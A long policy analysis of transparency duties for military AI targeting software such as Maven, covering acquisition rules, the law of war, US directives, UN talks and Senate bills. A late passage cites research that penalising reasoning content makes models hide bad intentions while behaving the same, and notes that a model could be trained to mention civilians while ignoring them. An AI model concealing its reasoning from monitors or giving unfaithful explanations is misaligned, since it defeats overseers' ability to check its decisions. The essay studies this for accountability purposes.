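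Some variation can remain because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and they may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

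An explanation generated afterwards has further weaknesses. If the model's input includes news of the strike, the outcome may shape its explanation. Marijan points out that a simpler model that imitates the original only approximates it. Above all, the commander never saw these explanations, so they can't show what the commander knew.

The stored explanation proves only what was on the screen, and it may misrepresent why the model chose its answer. To study why, investigators need to rerun the model, preferably many times, with and without the database entry. They can do this properly only if the armed force has saved the model and its inputs or has required the supplier to keep them.

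### What acquisition rules require

Recording the model version in the decision record is useful only if someone can look up what that version contained. In the United States, that depends largely on the documents a programme produces when the military buys the software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Defense Department's main process for buying software. Its planning phase requires strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity, intellectual property and long-term support, as well as a plan to protect sensitive technology.

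Lugo and Davis traced how these requirements would apply to a hypothetical system that turns images, radar and intercepted signals into targeting recommendations and, for comparison, to conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated the guidance on each of five subjects as explicit, partial or absent.

Only testing received "explicit" for the targeting system, and even there much of the detail on AI is in supplementary guidance that a programme office could overlook. The other four were partial:

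- *Data:* Programmes must plan for the rights to use and maintain their data, but no rule sets minimum requirements for documenting its origin, the quality of its labels or its versions.
- *Traceability:* Cybersecurity rules are strong, but they don't clearly require a record linking each release to its data, training settings, model weights and deployed configuration.
- *Updates:* No standard trigger requires retraining or a new authorisation when performance declines, so an office might treat a new model as an ordinary software update.
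- *Human oversight:* Department policy asks for it in general terms, but the pathway has no required oversight plan or review gate.

The traceability gap matters most for investigations. Lugo and Davis warn that after a targeting failure, a programme might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software exploit, poisoned data or a compromised model. Ordinary version control was generally enough for the flight planner. Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the pathway, with a required data annex, a documented chain from data to model weights, and set triggers for retraining and returning to an earlier version.

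One analyst made all the ratings, which cover only the written rules. A programme office can document more or less than those rules require. The findings may also not fully apply to Maven. The Pentagon made Maven a formal programme in 2026, but Lugo and Davis note that the department has bought large Palantir products through licences and platform contracts. Their hypothetical system, by contrast, was custom-built to run near the front line.

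### Secrecy and outside accountability

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces began strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Later that month, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said algorithms had helped identify the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

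Two years later, journalists asked whether AI had contributed. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars, which investigates civilian harm in war, has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and says the assessments have not covered the technology used to choose targets.

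If the second answer is accurate, the military itself could not have answered the question, so secrecy was not the main obstacle. The remedy could take little work. Airwars also reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products made with AI. Staff could copy that disclosure into the record of each strike that uses such a product.

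In other cases, outsiders had to wait for information that already existed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that few people knew of Maven's role at the time. The military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

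Delayed disclosure can work better than that. An American file on a May 2017 strike that killed two civilians recorded a vehicle's speed as the reason for the attack. Officials who watched the footage afterwards quickly identified the dead as children. As Airwars notes, the file became public more than three years later. By then its release was unlikely to endanger the operation, and outsiders could judge whether the vehicle's speed had justified the attack.

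The military has a strong case for withholding the identity of sources, plans for coming strikes and the details of models still in use. It can also reasonably avoid publishing unfinished findings that may prove wrong. In July, when more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified account of the Minab strike within a week, a Pentagon official answered that the investigation was continuing (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That answer becomes less convincing each month, especially since investigators had submitted a report in April.

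Secrecy about who is responsible is harder to defend. In November, the Pentagon's AI office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, listed only its two most senior officials on its website, and spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Savan Kong, a former defence official, as saying that this "isn't a minor detail". A director's name would hardly help an enemy deceive the software, and Congress needs to know whom to question.

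For most disputed strikes, the best compromise is probably to give the full record to people outside the chain of command who have the necessary clearances, such as inspectors general and congressional committee staff, and let them publish their conclusions without the sensitive evidence. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly calls for documentation that supports independent review as well as internal record-keeping. The public would still have to trust the reviewers, and the reviewers would need enough staff to read the files. That capacity has been shrinking inside the Pentagon. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the department's specialist office on civilian harm, by about 90%.

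## What the law of war and current policy already require

Several rules in the law of war require people to know certain things before they attack. A commander who relies on software may not know them unless the software shows the basis for its recommendation. No treaty on the conduct of war requires a computer to explain its recommendations, and whether the existing rules amount to such a duty depends on what else could give the commander the same knowledge.

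### Duties before and during an attack

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires armed forces to take precautions in attack, including verifying targets and calling off attacks that prove unlawful. It also requires them to take "constant care" to spare civilians throughout their operations, including the months spent maintaining target lists before a strike.

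*Feasible* has a fairly settled meaning. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) uses the definition from another weapons treaty, which is whatever is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An analyst with ten minutes to spare can feasibly open yesterday's image of the supposed depot, but a Patriot crew with a missile approaching can't make a comparable check.

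Article 52 also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school, a house or another normally civilian building is not being put to military use. A commander who has seen only "ammunition depot, 92%" may have no reason for doubt, even though the awning and the queue outside the depot would have given one. The rule therefore gives least protection when the screen leaves out the evidence of civilian use.

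More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including every NATO member except the United States and Turkey, as well as Australia, Russia, Ukraine and China. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The treaty therefore did not bind any of the three in the 2026 war.

Customary law fills most of this gap. It consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets among these rules. The American government criticised the study's methods, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless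 the available information indicates otherwise.

### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier, when a state develops or buys a new "weapon, means or method of warfare." The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law also requires such reviews. The United States has carried them out under its own policy since the 1970s.

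An autonomous weapon clearly needs a legal review. It's less clear whether decision-support software does, because it doesn't strike anything itself, but some lawyers consider it a means or method of warfare because it can heavily shape attacks. To review the depot system properly, a lawyer would need test results from similar towns, a list of known failures and an account of how the software treats old records. The lawyer could then find that the software doesn't account for the age of its evidence, but couldn't find that this entry is nine years old, because the review would take place long before anyone nominated the building.

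Human Rights Watch argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can test it, which leaves reviewers without the information they need. Updates make this worse because a new model can behave differently from the one the lawyers approved. Lugo and Davis found that the Pentagon's software rules have no standard trigger for a new authorisation when performance declines.

### Sullivan's argument

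Writing for the Lieber Institute, West Point professor Scott Sullivan argues that these rules depend on explanation even though they don't mention it. The law requires commanders to make judgements, and Sullivan doubts that anyone can make them without knowing what a recommendation is based on.

Sullivan's best example for distinction is the civilian who loses protection from attack while taking a direct part in hostilities. The US Navy's legal handbook has no fixed definition of direct participation and instructs combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A commander who receives only a score for a person's travel and phone contacts doesn't have those facts, so approving a strike would mean adopting the software's determination.

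Proportionality compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. Sullivan accepts that software may estimate the harm well. Military advantage is much harder to estimate because it changes with the course of the war. Canada requires an "honest and reasonable expectation" that an attack will contribute to success, and Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" of advantage are possible. If software has already weighed harm against advantage, the commander may not know how it did so.

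This objection applies to some systems more than others. If a program forecasts two civilian deaths, people still have to weigh those deaths, and they need to know the assumptions behind the forecast. But if a program ranks strike options, the ranking already reflects a tradeoff between civilian harm and speed, munitions and the chance of success, and a commander who picks the first option accepts that tradeoff without having seen it.

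On precautions, Sullivan points out that a commander can hardly verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection and how much weight each piece carried. Sullivan also cites a reading of "constant care" that requires awareness of the situation "at all times". In the depot's case, this would mean learning that a bus had stopped at the street entrance after the strike was approved.

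### Reasonable judgement on the available information

The law is usually understood to judge commanders by what they reasonably believed. The best-known precedent concerns Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered the destruction of much of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They did not follow as he feared. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could have justified the decision. Britain took a similar position when it ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, declaring that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them.

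On this view, a commander can lawfully rely on a tested instrument without understanding how it works. Commanders already rely on radar, though few officers could explain how it processes signals, and on informants, whose brains nobody can inspect. If tests show that software identifies depots correctly, the commander may act on its output as they would on a radar track.

Good officers ask whether an informant personally saw the ammunition he reports or heard about it from a cousin, and when. The software can show where its information came from and when it was recorded, without anyone having to understand a neural network. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar standard in 2003, when it judged an attack by what a "reasonably well-informed person" would have expected from reasonable use of the available information. Under that standard, a commander who could check a record's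 date but doesn't has not made reasonable use of the record.

Test results only partly substitute for checking the individual target. Suppose the software has been right about 980 of 1,000 depots. The commander knows that about 20 in every 1,000 will be wrong but not whether this building is one of them, and the duty to verify applies to this building. If somebody can check a recent image in two minutes, the 98% record does not justify skipping that check. The record matters more when no further check is possible, as in air defence, or when a weapon attacks only a narrow class of objects, such as active radars.

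Independent verification is the better answer to Sullivan. The law requires knowledge of the facts, and an explanation of the software's reasoning is only one way to get it. If an analyst studies a fresh image and finds soldiers unloading crates of shells, the commander has verified the target, regardless of why the software nominated it.

Even so, the check has to use a different source from the software's, and the analyst can't tell whether it does unless the system shows where its evidence came from. This part of Sullivan's argument holds despite the reply, and it supports a duty to show sources and dates much better than a duty to explain how a model works internally.

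Sullivan considers the mismatch between neural networks and human thinking the greatest obstacle to understanding these systems. Human Rights Watch lists other obstacles: missing information about the data, interactions between components, official and commercial secrecy, poor documentation, and too little time or training. An armed force could fix many of these. In the depot's case, the missing facts were a date and part of a photograph. When a display could easily show such facts, it is hard to argue that checking them wasn't feasible.

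### Time pressure and blame

A commander with 90 seconds might still say there was no time, but Human Rights Watch argues that a military should not be able to "manufacture the very time pressure" it then uses as an excuse. An armed force that chose to strike 1,000 targets in a day when it could have struck 400 can't use its own schedule to justify skipping checks.

That reading is persuasive but not settled. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so a government could argue that a fast opening attack prevented later losses. That argument is more plausible when the targets are launchers than when they are fixed buildings.

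Information on a screen also changes who can be blamed. The duty to cancel an attack begins when a problem "becomes apparent", so a commander who has seen the clinic's queue must act on it, but may have made an honest mistake if it never appeared on the screen. This gives a cautious headquarters an unfortunate reason to show its commanders less. The duty of constant care reduces that incentive because it also covers those who build and maintain the system, but a prosecutor would find it much easier to prove that one person ignored a warning than that many people failed to provide one.

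*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) claims that the law requires an autonomous weapon's choices to be predictable and explainable in advance. Article 57 does not mention either requirement. Human Rights Watch makes a narrower and more accurate claim, that attackers must be able to anticipate a weapon's *effects* because they can't otherwise limit them. Explaining each choice may help attackers do this, but so may testing, a small search area or a short time limit.

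Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to its operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that anyone could be convicted, because the operators had chosen a type of target and international criminal law normally requires intent. Others hold that whoever launches such a weapon remains responsible for the precautions taken beforehand.

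Both could be right, because a state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But this case is poor evidence that explanations would prevent such harm. The drone hit a building on its way, and explaining how it recognised propane tanks would not have prevented that. Its operators needed to know how well it avoided obstacles near civilians.

Human rights law may also require states to be open, after a strike, about the systems they used. Human Rights Watch argues that states can't provide a remedy to victims without this openness. In the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq, the US military could not say whether AI had helped to choose the target. But the United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty applies to its conduct abroad.

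### Directive 3000.09

American policy is more specific than any of these treaties, at least for weapons. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) binds Department of Defense staff, although the secretary can change it without Congress. It chiefly requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

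This is close to a duty to explain, but the directive doesn't cover decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which could close this gap.

The directive's wording is also loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it never defines an "appropriate" level of judgement or names who decides it. The 2023 version also replaced "shall" with "will", which Human Rights Watch considers weaker, though a Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional. In a 2018 paper quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the American government defended "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every situation. A missile defence battery and a strike on a warehouse do need different levels of judgement, but such a flexible term leaves little for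 an inspector to enforce.

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which DefenseScoop (2026) describes as speeding up AI adoption and reversing several Biden-era oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the updated policy should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum calls for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

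Explainability is not one of those four qualities. A commander could have full control over the depot system, with the ability to stop it in one click, and still see no reason to stop it because the screen does not show how old the record is.

A week after the memorandum, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. In July, Just Security published an analysis arguing that the directive needed tighter definitions but no overhaul, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

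The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, but its plans for autonomous weapons have moved ahead. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The memo sets dates for nominating a commander, creating career fields and consulting Congress about the command's powers. Vincent mentions no date for new rules on autonomy. The 2023 directive remains the best public guide to American policy until a new version replaces it.

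The main American standard for decision support is *traceability*, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under it, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how developers built it, and others should be able to audit the data sources and methods. The principle covers Maven, but an analyst could understand Maven in general and still not know why it nominated a particular building as a target.

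Compliance is uneven too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in October that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). By February 2026, the office that oversees responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*), too few to check much across the whole department.

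### Allied and international commitments

Other governments have adopted principles that are broader than the American directive but harder to enforce:

| Commitment | Legal force | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's AI strategy (2021) | Political commitment by the allies | AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| British policy on defence AI (2022) | Government policy | The relevant people must understand systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways to make this possible |
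| Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) | Advice from defence researchers | Traceability is one of five subjects to consider |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Non-binding | Methods, data sources and documentation must be "transparent and auditable"; training must cover a system's limits |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Binding law | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

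The British policy comes closest to requiring an explanation for a particular recommendation, because it covers outputs and makes understanding part of the design. A score of 92% with no supporting evidence would be hard to reconcile with the policy. But it accepts that complete transparency is neither desirable nor practicable, and it lets the defence ministry decide how much understanding is appropriate. Britain and Australia also have firmer obligations as parties to Additional Protocol I, including weapons reviews under Article 36.

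NATO revised its strategy in 2024 and kept the original principles but, as Sullivan points out, set no goals for explainability. The US-led Political Declaration doesn't mention explainability. Sullivan objects that it covers the materials that go into a model but not the model itself. Even perfect records of how engineers trained the depot system would not show that one database entry decided this score. The declaration's commitment to training personnel would help a commander more, since it is partly meant to reduce automation bias.

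The United States and China both declined to join a more recent declaration on responsible military AI, even though it was non-binding, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. An expert cited there attributes China's refusal partly to doubts about vague terms such as "responsible use".

Under the EU's AI Act, software that sorts job applicants is high-risk, so it must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output, keep automatic logs and allow human oversight. The Act imposes none of these requirements on a system used only to nominate buildings for attack. EU governments excluded military systems because defence is largely a national responsibility and humanitarian law already applies, but humanitarian law has no equivalent rule on logs or displays.

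### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The countries that might agree on a common rule have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without further intervention.

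At consultations in January, some participants complained that the draft was missing previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. In a United Nations transcript from later in the year, the chair says he removed another much-debated paragraph and acknowledges objections to the word "shall".

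Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the draft as a baseline and not to weaken its definition. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate based on the text. According to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Russia and the United States were among those opposed to a new binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient.

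The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a meeting the following week, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include human judgement and control, accountability measures, and steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. He said those steps rest on a requirement that the "use and anticipated effects" of such weapons "in different circumstances can be understood".

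In his account, this requirement is the closest the text comes to explanation, and it concerns what a weapon is likely to do. A commander could meet it with good test results and strict limits on the area and duration of an attack, without learning why the weapon chose a particular vehicle. The requirement would have been relevant to the drone in Zaporizhzhia, whose operators needed to anticipate how it would behave near buildings.

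Governments reacted very differently to the outcome. Austria's delegate called for negotiations on a binding protocol and said a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. Britain and China welcomed the report and supported a new mandate for further work. Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the text for giving no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons, and for doing too little about weapons that lose contact with their operators.

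The group recommended that a Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work, so any participating state could block a mandate for a treaty. Even a treaty based on these elements would cover weapons that engage targets by themselves, so it would not require Maven to show an analyst anything.

### The June exchanges on military AI

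A separate UN process covers decision support. General Assembly resolution 80/58, adopted in December 2025, set up informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, which were held in Geneva in June 2026. Governments and other organisations took part, but the exchanges could not create binding rules.

In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch called on states to "require predictability, reliability, explainability, and traceability in all systems". It also called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states had adopted this and other safeguards. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation, and its demands go well beyond what the law now requires.

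They would also be very hard to meet. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches an output, so if "explainability" means a complete account, the moratorium would keep most current AI out of targeting indefinitely. Human Rights Watch may well accept that result, but governments that have just built their campaigns around such software are unlikely to. A requirement to show each source, its date and any contrary evidence would be much easier to meet and would have a firmer basis in the existing duty to verify targets.

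## How a transparency duty could be written into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own AI policy alone, but it needs Congress to change a statute. In June 2026, three Democratic senators introduced bills that would legally require some transparency about military AI. Each bill contains a clause that might have helped the commander looking at the supposed depot, but also leaves ways to comply without providing that help.

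### The Kelly, Schiff and Gillibrand bills

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* covers autonomous weapons and any other "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates. It would therefore cover the depot software. Section 3(b)(4) requires that operators have "sufficient information regarding weapon system status and decision logic" to understand, oversee and control the system. Section 3(b)(5) requires records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that reviewers can check compliance after an attack.

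The bill doesn't define "decision logic". In a program that follows written rules, it could mean the rules. In a neural network, it could mean the weights, a heat map, a list of each input's contribution or a paragraph of generated text. The depot's supplier might claim to comply by providing a manual that explains that the software combines records, images and messages into a score. All the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". But the duty to inform operators is firmer than the duties to allow supervision and intervention, which are further limited by the phrase "when appropriate given system design".

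Kelly's bill is weakest on enforcement. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic testing of weapons, would certify only autonomous weapons that can operate without human supervision, so nobody would certify the depot software. The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The repository would include cases in which AI selected a target in violation of the rules of engagement but nobody attacked it, so other units could learn from an analyst who spotted the clinic in time.

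Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* has more detailed requirements:

- Section 3(b)(2)(C) requires records much like Kelly's.
- Section 3(d) requires technologies and data sources that are "explainable to the greatest extent possible by relevant personnel" with the necessary clearance.
- Section 3(e)(3) requires feedback to operators, in real time or nearly so, on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon".

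The word "by" in section 3(d) means the software would comply if an engineer at headquarters could explain it, even if the commander could not. Section 3(e)(3) is much more useful, because a nine-year-old database entry is plainly a data quality problem.

However, Schiff's bill probably doesn't cover the depot software. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, rank or recommend targets. Section 10 exempts systems that are not weapon systems and systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets. A lawyer could argue that Maven does more than identify targets because it matches them with weapons, but Maven would still have to count as a weapon system or part of one.

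Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* avoids this problem by defining systems by what they do. Its list of high-consequence uses includes "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations", which is what the depot software does. A senior official would have to approve each such use in writing, after checking, among other things, that it had adequate logs. Section 4(c)(3) would require the accountable decision-maker to have the information needed to understand the basis for significant recommendations, "to the extent technically feasible".

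That is the closest of the three to what a commander needs. But the duty applies to a decision-maker *or* a chain of decision-makers, so if the analyst could open the database entry and the commander could not, the Pentagon might argue that the chain had access. It could also easily cite the words "technically feasible" to excuse a neural network whose calculations nobody can fully explain, though hardly to excuse a missing date.

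### The defence authorisation bill

A transparency duty would most likely become law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The 2026 act already requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the research institute LawAI. The House and Senate bills for 2027 would go further.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the AI text mostly follows a bill from Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial additions from Senator Kelly's bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) also describe Kelly's addition in *Sen.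 Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. According to Liang's summary, it keeps two of Kelly's ideas, requiring that people in control receive adequate monitoring data and that the system keep records of target selection data and logic. If "monitoring data" means only data on whether the system is working, requiring it is weaker than requiring "decision logic". Section 1653 would require regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command, but a commander can be fully accountable for a decision without knowing about the database entry.

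The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. According to Just Security, section 1524 would require the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons and extend it to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The update would have to address auditability and traceability, but the Pentagon would decide what those terms require.

| Text | Covers the depot software? | What people must be able to see | Main limit |
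|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Yes | System status and "decision logic" | "To the maximum extent practicable" |
| Schiff | Probably not | Quality and sufficiency of the data, in or near real time | Exempts systems that only identify targets |
| Gillibrand | Yes | The basis for significant recommendations | "To the extent technically feasible" |
| Senate authorisation bill, June | Yes | Monitoring data, and records of target selection | Depends on how the Pentagon reads "monitoring data" |
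| House authorisation bill, section 1524 | Yes | Whatever the updated directive requires | The Pentagon writes the standard |

By mid-October the full House had passed its bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares that bill with the Senate committee's. Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, but differences remained (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Marcia Smith, 2026) describes the House committee's text as final.

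That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has nine divisions, including one on forests and another on water projects. The AI clauses are a small part of a very large negotiation. The table compares wording that lawmakers proposed between June and the autumn, and any of it may be missing from the December text. Congress usually votes on the compromise in December or January, and then the president must sign it.

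### Which systems, which people and when

A law that covers only weapons would miss most of the software that shapes targeting decisions. The House's phrase "materially influence" would cover that software but may cover too much, since a program that forecasts fuel supplies can influence an attack. A narrower law could cover only software that proposes, ranks or selects people or objects to attack. It should include ranking because people may never look at low-ranked nominations.

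Just Security also points out that the Senate bills focus on the decision to use force, while AI can introduce errors much earlier. The program that linked the two messages to the depot, for example, never recommended an attack. A statute could require source and date labels to stay attached as evidence passes from one program to the next, so that the last program can display them.

The duty should name the person who receives the information. "Operators" could mean the analyst who runs the software, and "relevant personnel" could mean almost anyone. The commander who approves the attack and any lawyer who advises on it need the main evidence.

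Timing is easier to define by events than by the clock, because "near-real time" could mean two seconds or ten minutes. A requirement to show the evidence before approval, and to show important changes before the last moment to call off the attack, would work at any speed. None of the bills specifies how much time supervisors must have to read the display, so one that appears a second before approval would satisfy most of them. Just Security also criticises the lack of a minimum reading time.

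### Standards, exceptions and penalties

A good statute would set a firm duty to show sources and dates and a flexible duty to explain how a model works. Phrases like "the greatest extent possible" make sense for explaining a neural network, because nobody knows how complete such an explanation could be. They make much less sense for simple facts such as a record's date, which the software can show, or mark as "unknown" if the record has none.

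Air defence needs an exception, since an operator can't read a list of sources while a missile approaches. Schiff's bill exempts certain defensive systems when there is too little time for a person to authorise each shot, but only if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Coons and Reed would exempt some systems that the defence secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, provided people supervise them continuously and Congress does not object. That exemption is riskier because the secretary could invoke it even when time is not short.

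Gillibrand's bill contains a better model for emergencies, although the provision concerns notifying Congress. The Pentagon would normally have to give Congress 15 days' notice before first using a new category of high-consequence AI, but in extraordinary circumstances it could do so up to 48 hours afterwards, with reasons. A transparency duty could likewise let a commander act first in an emergency and then explain why there was no time to examine the evidence.

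Penalties are hard to set because a very severe one may never be applied. Schiff's bill would require the secretary to review systems already in use and "immediately cease all use" of any that did not demonstrably comply. Switching off Maven during a war would be drastic, so the secretary would have a strong incentive to find that it complied. The same paragraph of the bill also weakens this penalty by calling for any justification for "continued use" while engineers fix the problem.

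Congress can also withhold money. One section of the Senate committee's own bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until he provides a briefing on a laboratory project. Another would hold back funds until the Pentagon reports on its software acquisition pathway and revises its use of the pathway. Congress could set a similar limit until it receives the results of an overdue test of targeting software. If the software fails the test, suspending its recommendations for the type of target concerned would be more proportionate than shutting down the whole system.

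### Why a duty to show reasoning is easy to meet

In the depot case, the language model's paragraph about trucks and messages would satisfy a statute that only required the software to "show the system's reasoning to the person approving an attack". An inspector would find clear, timely reasoning on the screen in plain English, but the commander would still not learn about the database entry.

Adding the word "faithful" to the legal duty would help only if someone could measure faithfulness well enough to enforce the requirement. The available tests are still too unreliable to support a single pass mark.

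Requiring the text to mention particular subjects could make matters worse. If the law required every explanation to discuss nearby civilians, a supplier could train the model to include a sentence about them every time. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that penalising certain content in a model's reasoning during training can lead the model to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. Similarly, a model trained to write about civilians might still give them no weight in its recommendation.

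### Duties that someone can test

A duty to show provenance is the easiest to check. An inspector can pick 50 past nominations at random and compare the source and date shown on the screen with the original records. If five have a wrong date or none at all, the display failed in 10% of the sample. The inspector doesn't need to understand how the model works. But this test can't show whether anyone noticed how old a record was.

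A second duty would be to disclose test results showing how faithfully any generated explanation on the screen reflects the system's reasoning, such as how often removing the evidence it cites changes the recommendation. The law need not set a minimum score yet. A commander who knows the score can treat a fluent explanation with suitable caution, provided the test used the same kind of target and the same text that users see.

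The most important measure is whether trained supervisors catch errors, because it reflects the combined effect of the software, the display and the training. Testers would also have to count how often supervisors reject correct nominations, since a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every error.

Small tests can't support a precise legal threshold. If supervisors reject 28 of 40 wrong nominations, their measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 84%. If they reject 140 of 200, the range narrows to roughly 64% to 76%. The first test couldn't show whether supervisors met a legal minimum of 80%, while the second would show fairly clearly that they didn't. Both ranges would be wider if the same few people judged many of the cases.

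A comparative test may work better than a fixed minimum. Supervisors could review some nominations with the display and equally difficult ones without it. The display would pass only if they caught more errors with it without rejecting many more sound nominations. The fuller display that Tatasciore and colleagues tested would probably have failed, because students caught hardly any more errors with it.

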